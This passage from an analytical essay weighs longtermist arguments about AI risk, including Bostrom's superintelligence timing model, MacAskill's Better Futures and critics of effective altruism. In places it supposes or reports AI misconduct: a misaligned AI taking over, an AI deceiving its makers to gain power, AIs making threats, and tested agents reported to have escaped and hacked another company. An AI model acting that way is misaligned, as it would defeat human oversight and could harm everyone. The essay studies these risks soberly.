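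Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when they should launch it, and his answer is much less favourable to long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal.

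His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, increases average life expectancy if

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

Launching AI would raise average life expectancy whenever the chance of death is below about 97%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high, and the figure depends heavily on AI defeating ageing. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the chance of death would have to be below 33% for launching to raise average life expectancy.

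People can also delay AI while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, so if the risk from AI is 20% today, a year's delay must reduce it to about 18% to make up for the deaths in that year. That death rate is too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, and at that rate a fall to about 19.4% would be enough. Bostrom's models may therefore understate how long people should wait when the best delay is only a few years.

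His other assumptions affect the launch date in different ways.

| Assumption | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|
| AI is more dangerous at the start | Usually later |
| Safety research progresses very quickly | Earlier, because a short wait is enough |
| Safety research progresses very slowly | Earlier, because waiting achieves little |
| People care less about years further in the future | Later, unless AI would make life much better |
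| Life after a successful launch is much better | Earlier, up to a limit |
| Each extra year matters less in a longer life | Later |
| Ordinary medicine greatly reduces deaths | Later |
| The worst-off people count for more | Earlier, because many of them are old or sick |

In many of these cases the best delay is less than ten years. Bostrom also considers what happens if researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. People would then do best to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The case for developing it quickly depends on this faster learning, which nobody can observe in advance.

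He adds that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Computers would also keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended.

Earlier models gave similar results. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher one. Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. This is compatible with his case for spending heavily on safety, since a person might want both a large safety budget and an early launch.

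### How critics answer Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on an online version of the paper objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Adding up years of life also leaves out much of what people value. Many would hate to risk their children's deaths, or the end of everything their society has built, even for a good chance of living much longer themselves.

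Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this as his overall way of judging the question. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view and is therefore worth studying separately. The paper sets aside future generations and makes no policy recommendations. These limits answer the charge that he wants companies to race ahead, but they also mean his results cannot settle when to launch superintelligence.

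In a 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that people who heard about AI without accepting longtermism might decide that AI's benefits to them outweighed the risk and try to speed up its development. He also worried that advocates who talked only about extinction would neglect other ways of losing a good future, such as an obedient AI that permanently imposed bad values.

### What longtermism changes

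Counting future people greatly reduces how much AI work has to achieve to be a better donation than bed nets. It also raises the amount a government can justify spending on that work. Even the small weight Jones gives to future people almost doubles his main result.

Longtermism can also decide between options that look equally good for people alive today. Alexander imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would choose to try to prevent the war, because the war would also stop future generations from existing. Alexander doubts that real choices are often this close.

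Longtermists and people who count only those alive today disagree much more when making AI safer means delaying it. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4%. That would save about 80 million people alive today in expectation, but roughly 600 million would die of other causes during the delay. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, someone who counts only present people should reject the delay. A longtermist who follows Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed should accept it, unless waiting would create nearly as much existential risk as it removed.

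## Longtermists who put other problems first

Someone can give the far future enormous weight without putting misaligned AI first. MacAskill helped write the standard case for strong longtermism and told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. But he argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that people choosing a problem today will generally do more good by working on other problems that AI creates than by joining the effort to prevent an AI takeover. He defines full AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert, at lower cost.

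### MacAskill's longer list

MacAskill keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and biorisk on the movement's list of causes and adds eleven more. These are some of the main additions:

| Problem | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI character | Companies train AI systems to behave badly in rare but critical moments, such as a constitutional crisis |
| AI-enabled coups | A small group uses obedient AI systems to seize power |
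| Digital minds | People create vast numbers of conscious AI systems and treat them as property |
| Space governance | Whoever reaches other star systems first keeps them for good |
| AI persuasion | People use AI to entrench false beliefs |

Solving alignment would not remove most of these dangers. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is more useful to someone planning a coup, because it will not refuse orders that soldiers might.

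MacAskill claims that the AI-related problems other than technical alignment and biorisk are together at least as important as those two. They are also more neglected. Technical safety researchers can join established fellowships, and some employers will pay them around $1 million a year including equity. Someone who wants to work on the rights of digital minds has hardly any comparable route. MacAskill suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He accepts that few organisations in these fields are ready to hire, as with work on AI takeover around 2014, so most people would need to start in other jobs and move later.

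MacAskill's argument is weaker if powerful AI is very close or an AI takeover is very likely. He admits that the new fields would achieve less if powerful AI arrived within about three years, and that reducing takeover risk may seem "essentially the only thing that matters" to someone who thinks the risk is very high. He adds that several people with much higher estimates than his still agree, to varying degrees, that the other problems are important.

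### Survival and flourishing

The theory behind the list comes from *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe from the quality of the future it then gets:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × value achieved if humanity survives

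Extinction has a value of 0. A value of 100% belongs to the "best feasible future", which is roughly what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. MacAskill illustrates the model with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future that achieves 10% of what it could:

1. The expected value is 80% × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible future.
2. Removing every threat to survival raises it to 100% × 10%, or 10%, a gain of 2 points.
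3. Making sure that survivors reach the best feasible future raises it to 80% × 100%, or 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The second shortfall is therefore 36 times as large as the first. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

The same calculation shows how high the risk of takeover must be before survival becomes the larger problem. The first three pairs of figures in this table are MacAskill's, and the others were added to test his concession.

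| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Size of the flourishing shortfall relative to the survival shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 50% | 10% | 9 times |
| 10% | 10% | Equal |
| 10% | 50% | One ninth |

The two shortfalls are equal when the chance of survival equals the percentage of their potential that survivors would achieve. A person who expects survivors to achieve only 10% of what they could would need to put the risk of catastrophe above 90% before survival became the larger problem. For someone more hopeful about survivors, survival would become the larger problem at a lower risk.

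In the *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) to the series, MacAskill guesses that the flourishing problem is about 100 times as large as the survival problem and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If the last two factors cancel, as he thinks they roughly do, work on flourishing should do about 100 times as much good as work on survival. Yet because he is so unsure about tractability, he claims only that work on flourishing is at least comparably valuable. That is the safer conclusion, since a hundredfold error in one guess would remove the whole advantage.

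MacAskill also thinks that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But 95% of the risk is in the badly run world, so a future saved by preventing a catastrophe is worth only 1.9% on average. He accepts that the correlation could go the other way. For example, if computers can do far more with the same hardware than people realise, AI is more dangerous, but a good future could also contain more value.

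### Would survivors fall far short?

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a "common-sense utopia" might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. In this future, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. If this is right, the figure of 10% is less absurd than it may seem.

Part of the reason is that a civilisation could reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. People might also choose the wrong kind of life. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have supported far more happiness. But if friendship and achievement matter in themselves,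 a galaxy of blissful machines would miss almost everything worthwhile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply, so one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future. A future that scores 90% on four factors and 5% on a fifth averages 73%, but the product of its scores is only 3%. If five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their product averages about 0.03, and only one in a thousand futures scores above about 0.48.

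This model assumes its conclusion to some extent, since adding factors always lowers the average. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be so far below the best that work on flourishing would be astronomically more important than work on survival. Since the model can be made to support almost any ratio between the importance of the two, it provides little evidence for a particular one.

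The measure of value also implies that if common-sense utopia is worth 10%, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble without hesitation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that their view is not intuitively obvious. If those people are right that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, and if survivors would probably reach something like it, survival becomes the larger problem. With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 90% if we survive, the survival problem is more than twice as large as the flourishing problem.

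Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is hard to find a plausible moral theory on which common-sense utopia comes close to the best possible future. The theory would need an upper limit on the value humanity can add to the universe, low enough for common-sense utopia to approach it. The limit would also have to apply after good and bad things are weighed against each other, or a small amount of suffering could outweigh everything else. They find such theories quite implausible. But someone can reasonably keep the intuition that common-sense utopia is wonderful if they are more confident in it than in any theory of value.

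*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* partly answers the charge that the series belittles good futures. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one could still be far better than today's world, and all the joy in it would be real.

People might also aim for the best future and reach it, however narrow the target. MacAskill once thought that survivors would achieve less than 1% of what they could, and arguments of this kind led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that trade is the most promising way to do this. If most people care little about digital minds and a minority care a great deal, the minority could pay the rest to treat digital minds well. Trade works less well between two groups that each want to fill the universe with their own ideal life, because they need the same resources.

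Forethought is more doubtful that everyone will come to share the correct values. People today agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and AI advisers may lead people who start with slightly different values to very different conclusions.

### Can anyone improve it now?

Most efforts to improve society fade or get reversed, so work on flourishing must produce changes that last as long as extinction would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could make such changes possible. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its goals, copy it perfectly and pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds other ways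 events this century could have permanent effects, including a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. He thinks people are fairly likely to develop some of these mechanisms within our lifetimes, but is not very confident that they will.

Even if the future does become fixed, people still have to work out how to make it better. A foundation can pay for protective equipment against a pandemic without asking every government to agree, but dividing other star systems fairly probably requires an international treaty. People may also resist some improvements out of self-interest, for example by refusing rights to AI systems that work for them. And because questions about distant galaxies will arise late, far more capable AI systems may redo whatever researchers achieve today.

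MacAskill mainly replies that work on AI takeover once looked just as hopeless. He attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he thought the subject was too speculative to have much influence. He now says he was wrong. Researchers made progress by starting with small versions of the problem in existing AI systems, and he thinks others could do the same here. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who owns the minerals in asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for dividing whole star systems.

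The history shows that a few researchers can build a field from almost nothing. It is weaker evidence that the field will improve the far future, because nobody knows how much AI safety research has reduced the risk of a takeover.

jackva, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the choice between survival and flourishing has much practical importance, since few projects predictably help with one and not the other. MacAskill's recent proposals partly support this. In an interview recorded in February 2026, Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, asked him about his current priorities. MacAskill suggested giving AI systems an income and setting standards for their welfare. This would be a step towards treating digital minds well, and it could also make a takeover less likely, because the systems would have something to lose.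 He also wants companies to train AI systems to dislike risk, so that a misaligned system would rather make a deal with humans than try to seize power. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, nobody could buy its cooperation for less than $500 trillion. A risk-averse AI might accept a modest but certain payment, provided it trusted people to pay.

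On other questions the two aims conflict. Some people who worry about existential risk want very few actors to control powerful AI, because each additional one might build a misaligned system or a biological weapon. MacAskill told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and would be less likely to correct them without equals to argue with. A donor who accepts both arguments has to decide how much extra danger to accept to avoid rule by a few.

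### Futures worse than extinction

Suffering-focused longtermists think the far future matters mainly because it could contain suffering on an enormous scale. They call the danger of such a future an "s-risk". Some hold that suffering always counts for more than happiness, while others think only that no amount of pleasure for other people can outweigh extreme suffering. On either view, a future that contains enough suffering is worse than extinction, even if most of its inhabitants are happy.

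The amount of suffering needed to outweigh the happiness in a future depends on how much weight suffering gets. If a civilisation devotes 99% of its resources to happy lives and 1% to miserable ones, the misery outweighs the happiness only if each unit of misery counts more than 99 times as much as a unit of happiness. If only one part in a million goes to miserable lives, the weight must be about a million. The dispute is therefore partly about ethics and partly about how common suffering will be. People who hold that no amount of happiness can make up for one case of torture need not estimate either number, but they must accept that a universe of flourishing people with a single torture victim is worse than an empty one. Many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the view.

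In Forethought's model, making survival more likely lowers the total value if the future would be negative on average. With an average of −5%, for example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% lowers the total from −4% to −4.5%. MacAskill's comparison assumes that the average is positive, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the multiplying model for leaving out negative futures. MacAskill does discuss them elsewhere. He notes that even if the average future is good, the futures that people save from catastrophe could be bad on balance, because a world in serious danger may also be more likely to produce terrible suffering. He says that, depending on a person's values and view of tractability, s-risks "might be the top priority".

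Suffering could spread even if nobody wanted it. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer only because Bob cares about them. Advanced AI systems with different goals might make similar threats on a far larger scale. In 2018 Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", an extra concern for something harmless. Anyone threatening the AI would then have reason to target that instead, and carrying out the threat would make nobody suffer.

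For suffering-focused longtermists, a misaligned AI that killed everyone and covered the galaxy with lifeless factories would be terrible for the people it killed, but the factories would not suffer. A civilisation that survived and ran its economy on miserable digital workers could be far worse. These longtermists therefore have more reason to work on digital minds, threats and cruel rulers than on extinction. They can still oppose extinction because they respect the many people who want humanity to continue, or because they are unsure of their own moral views.

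MacAskill's latest work on population ethics moves further away from them. He told Wiblin that he has been developing a "saturation view", on which each additional copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the one before. He said its main drawback is that more suffering of a kind that already exists can add only a limited amount of badness, however many beings experience it.

### A future run by misaligned AI

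A misaligned AI that took control might build a civilisation of its own, so for longtermists the benefit of preventing a takeover depends on how that future compares with a human-led one:

benefit = reduction in the chance of takeover × (value of a human-led future − value of an AI-led future)

If a human-led future is worth 10% and an AI-led one is worth nothing, each percentage point of takeover risk removed adds 0.1 points of value. If the AI-led future is worth 5%, the benefit halves. If the two are equal, preventing a takeover does nothing for the far future, although people alive today could still lose their lives or freedom in one. MacAskill's low estimate for human-led futures makes this comparison more important, because an AI-led future would not have to be very good to match them.

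Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some unaligned AI systems might be good successors to humanity. He warns against assuming this about an AI just because people sympathise with it, since a being can deserve kindness without being fit to run the universe. His example of a possible good successor is an intelligent civilisation that scientists produce by simulating evolution. Its members might care about many of the things that humans care about, and humans in their position would hope that their creators would trust them with the future. The example gives less reason to expect good successors among AI systems that companies train to perform tasks, because these have a very different history.

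The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks utilitarians have little reason to expect a human-led future to contain much more wellbeing than an AI-led one. Most people spend their money mainly on themselves and their families, and very few want to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. AI systems may be conscious, and because they learn from human writing, they may pick up many human concerns.

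One reply is that AI systems may not be conscious. If they are not, and their only goal is to manufacture some useless object, their future would be worth almost nothing on most views. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be conscious, so this possibility lowers the expected value of an AI-led future but does not settle what that future would be worth.

Another reply to Barnett's argument is that a human-led future can go well even if most people are not altruists. A small minority of altruists could obtain much of what they want through trade, which Forethought considers the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential. A takeover by many copies of one AI would leave nobody to trade with. This reply is weaker if several AI systems with different goals would share control, or if a dictator would rule the human-led future.

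Forethought finds it less plausible than people who fear an AI takeover often assume that, with enough reflection, humans would agree about what is valuable and AI systems would not. If the best future is a very narrow target, shared human instincts are unlikely to lead everyone to it. If people did agree on it, the cause would have to be something more general, such as the strength of the moral arguments, which might persuade AI systems too. In that case a takeover would be much less bad than longtermists usually suppose. But an AI might understand a moral argument without acting on it, and one that had deceived its makers to gain power would already have shown little interest in their welfare.

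A takeover could also be worse than extinction by other means. MacAskill thinks that if a pandemic killed every human, another species would more likely than not eventually develop a civilisation. He also thinks there is a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. A misaligned AI that spread through space could take the resources these successors would have used well. This gives longtermists a reason to prioritise AI over pandemics even if the two are equally likely to kill everyone.

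MacAskill thinks some people should try to improve the future that would follow a loss of human control. Developers could choose the values they train into AI so that the system still produces something good if they lose control of it. This work matters most to people who consider a takeover very likely. If the chance of a takeover is 90% and a human-led future is worth 10%, cutting the risk to 80% adds one percentage point to the expected value of the future. Leaving the risk at 90% but raising the value of an AI-led future from nothing to 1% adds 0.9 points, almost as much.

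## Critics who reject longtermism and its focus on AI

Longtermists who disagree about which problem to put first still all estimate how much good the future could contain and how far people today could change it. Many outside critics think this method is itself a mistake, because it hides injustice, draws money away from harms that AI already causes, or gives a few people an excuse to overrule everyone else. Other critics mainly object to slowing AI down.

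### Unjust institutions

The philosopher Alice Crary set out the political objection in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). Her argument begins with effective altruism:

1. Effective altruists compare actions by their effects on wellbeing, which they try to judge from a detached viewpoint outside any particular society.
2. Nobody can properly understand racism or the dispossession of Indigenous peoples from that viewpoint, because understanding these wrongs requires knowing how the institutions behind them arose and whom they serve.
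3. Effective altruists therefore pay for separate remedies, such as medicines, and neglect the movements that challenge those institutions.
4. Longtermists keep this method and add a reason to care less about present suffering, since any disaster that humanity could survive looks small beside extinction.

Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord wrote that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill's best guess was that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Crary thinks that asking whether humanity would survive extreme warming draws attention away from the people climate change is already killing and displacing, many of them from groups that have long been mistreated. She also thinks rich donors like longtermism because it involves no criticism of the economic system that made them rich.

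Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo have replied that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from evaluating social movements. Suppose a campaign for land reform costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of winning a law that would save 50,000 lives. In expectation, it saves 1,000 lives at $1,000 each, which is much cheaper than saving them with bed nets. Crary answers that counting lives saved leaves out the injustice. If a dictator took a people's land but raised their incomes, a measure of wellbeing could record only the gain. Effective altruists can accept that people have rights which no gain in wellbeing justifies violating. But those rights limit what a donor may do, and don't determine how much the donor should spend on ending injustices committed by others.

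The objection is harder for longtermists to answer than for donors to malaria programmes. Someone who funds only tested programmes can turn down the land campaign because the 2% is a guess. Longtermists accept such guesses about AI, so they need another reason to decline, such as AI's larger stakes. Some longtermists work on institutions, and MacAskill's list of problems includes coups and the ownership of other star systems. But these are mostly questions about who might gain power later, and Crary asks about the people who hold it now.

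One of her points could persuade a longtermist. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, through political instability, than directly. If his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change covers only the direct danger, and instability caused by warming raises his total risk of 1 in 6 by a twentieth, that instability would add about 0.8 percentage points, or eight times the direct risk. Climate change would then rank far above nuclear war on his list, though still well below AI.

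Singer is sceptical of longtermism too. He doubts this is a uniquely important moment in history, and he thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else. Crary rejects this alternative as well, because it keeps the method she objects to.

### Eugenics and utopia

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of these ideas. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group longtermism and effective altruism with five other movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI go back to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people talk about "safety"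 to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

Crary cites as evidence an anti-Black email that Bostrom wrote in the mid-1990s and his 2023 apology for it, whose wording she also considers racist. She also cites Beckstead's 2013 thesis, in which he argued that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and productive.

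None of this history shows that longtermism is false. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who did much to develop randomised experiments, was a committed eugenicist, but that doesn't make trials of malaria medicine any less reliable. Extinction would be just as bad if some of the people who warned about it were racists. But their history is a reason to look closely at judgments that nobody can test, such as what the best possible future would contain.

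Beckstead's argument is a more serious problem for longtermists because it follows from a premise many of them accept. If effects on the far future matter most, a small difference in what two people contribute to later generations can outweigh the equal value of their lives. Beckstead has since added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Longtermists can also reasonably reply that nobody can predict what saving one person will lead to centuries later, but they then have to explain why they can predict the effects of a grant for AI research.

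Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which developers can check for safety, instead of AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building superintelligence for very different reasons. People who reject each other's philosophy could therefore still support some of the same limits on AI companies.

### Attention to present harms

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published a fuller version of the distraction objection in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) agree that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. They object to calculations in which even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any harm to people alive today. Under such calculations, algorithmic discrimination or the poor treatment of workers who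 train AI could never come first. The probabilities are also experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and Loi and colleagues think presenting them as numbers makes them look more reliable than they are.

Some critics suspect that longtermists favour dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, which could make countries less able to cooperate and so unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they don't estimate the probability of either. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does today may make other existential risks worse. If so, longtermists have reason to work on present harms because of their own concern for the future.

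The critics' point about calculation applies to strong longtermism but is weaker against people who worry about AI for the sake of those alive today.

The claim that AI safety takes money from work on present harms needs more evidence. Loi and colleagues report that Coefficient Giving had directed $336 million to AI safety research, but that figure doesn't show what the foundation would otherwise have funded. If the money would mostly have gone to malaria nets and hen welfare campaigns, work on biased algorithms lost little. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction.

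Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed ratings of immediate harms.

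| Study (2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | Capability rose by 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact fell by 0.42 and likelihood rose by 0.36 on ten-point scales, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple tests |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, impact and likelihood all rose slightly, none significantly after correction |

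The fall in May came very close to statistical significance, but it did not recur in the larger June study. In the February and June studies, the same headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in June still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

These results suggest that the public can worry about more than one kind of risk at a time. But money a foundation spends on one risk can't be spent on another, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how funders divide their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also don't show what institutions put on their agendas or how regulators divide their attention.

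Loi and colleagues also argued that AI companies can safely talk about extinction because it does not threaten their near-term profits. That is harder to believe now. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing, according to The Economist's October leader *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which the Hindustan Times republished.

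### Power in a few hands

The Economist praises effective altruists for their charity and for repeatedly predicting how fast AI would improve, but calls the movement dangerous. It doubts that anyone can weigh the interests of trillions of future people when their number and much else are uncertain. It warns that people who believe they act for those trillions may stop caring about their neighbours' rights and opinions, as Lenin did when he decided that Marxist intellectuals understood workers' interests better than workers did. Although it does not expect political violence from effective altruists, it fears that controlling AI will give them great power, and that many of them in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with it.

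The Economist also argues that when reasoning leads to an intolerable conclusion, one of the steps must be wrong. Such a conclusion is a good reason to recheck the steps, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. Many people once found the abolition of slavery intolerable, and the mistake was in their reaction.

Critics often cite FTX as proof of the danger. In 2012 MacAskill advised Bankman-Fried, then a student, to "earn to give", meaning to take a highly paid job to donate more. FTX's charitable fund later committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) blames a morality in which good consequences excuse taking part in something immoral.

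Bankman-Fried may not have believed in that morality. According to The New Republic, he admitted to a journalist after the collapse that his talk of altruism had disguised a pursuit of wealth and power. If so, the fraud is weak evidence about where longtermist reasoning leads, and stronger evidence that the movement badly misjudged a donor on whom it relied. Crary says effective altruists had warned about his conduct years earlier. She nevertheless considers the fraud a side issue, because she thinks the movement does harm even when its donors obey the law.

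Longtermists reply that their view does not permit fraud. Greaves and MacAskill deny that expected benefits alone can override serious moral constraints. Even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to follow rules, because people who convince themselves that a fraud would do good are usually wrong. Suppose one in ten of them is right, and a fraud does 1 unit of good if they are right and 1 unit of harm if they are wrong. Acting on such a belief then has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

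The sum changes if the money might help save humanity. If a justified fraud is worth 1,000 units, the expected value becomes 100 − 0.9, or about 99. A rule that depends on calculation can therefore fail when people think the stakes are enormous. An appeal to moral uncertainty has the same weakness. Someone who gives a 20% chance to the view that stealing is always wrong has a reason not to steal for charity, but a large enough future could outweigh that reason if they average across moral theories. Longtermists avoid this result only if they treat some prohibitions as fixed, which is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's argument.

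Crary thinks that even longtermists who oppose extreme measures offer too few safeguards against them. Stating a principle in a philosophy paper won't stop a billionaire from ignoring it, and nobody leads the movement or has the authority to discipline its donors. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP in an interview published in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that having no leader is a good thing. Having no leader does make it harder for the movement to act as a bloc.

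Critics on the right make a similar complaint about power. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, who compares AI safety advocates to a Marxist vanguard that restricts everyone else for their own good. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* (2026) accuses effective altruists of putting their calculations above constitutional processes, citing Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

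The objection applies less to people who ask a legislature to regulate AI, since the public's representatives can refuse. Executives who decide for themselves what a powerful system may do have much more power, particularly if few companies can build one. MacAskill shares part of this worry, since he wants power over AI to be spread widely.

### The case against slowing AI

The dispute with the Trump administration grew quickly in September 2026. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer traces it to the longtermist concern with AI. OpenAI had disclosed in July that agents it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. An Anthropic employee resigned in September, warning that AI might kill everyone, and three days later Amodei called for slower development.

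The Department of War answered with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian" and that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Singer replied in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that donations through GiveWell should save over 340,000 lives. That is a fair answer to the memo, but whether AI companies should slow down doesn't depend on the insults or the lives saved. People outside effective altruism also fear AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

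Accelerationists have a serious argument behind their abuse. They think faster technological progress is among the best things that can happen to humanity, so delaying it also harms people. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence involve the same trade-off. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by about 0.08 percentage points to save as many people alive today as it would let die. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% may find that easy to believe, but if the total risk is 0.1%, the delay would have to remove three quarters of it.

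The Trump administration's main argument is about China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has said that trying to stop technology is like ordering the tides to stop, so the United States might as well lead (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*). Officials also worry that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, according to Nolan and Forlini. This is a much weaker reason to accept a risk of extinction.

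The argument about China is stronger if AI stays obedient, because it then matters a great deal which country controls it. A system that nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it, so winning the race would be no advantage. Suppose that slowing down in the United States would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raise the chance that China leads from 20% to 40%. Slowing down would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than a tenth as bad as a takeover. Someone concerned with people alive today might think it is, since a takeover could kill all of them. A longtermist who expects the leading country to impose its values permanently might disagree, and would then have a reason to oppose a slowdown by the United States alone.

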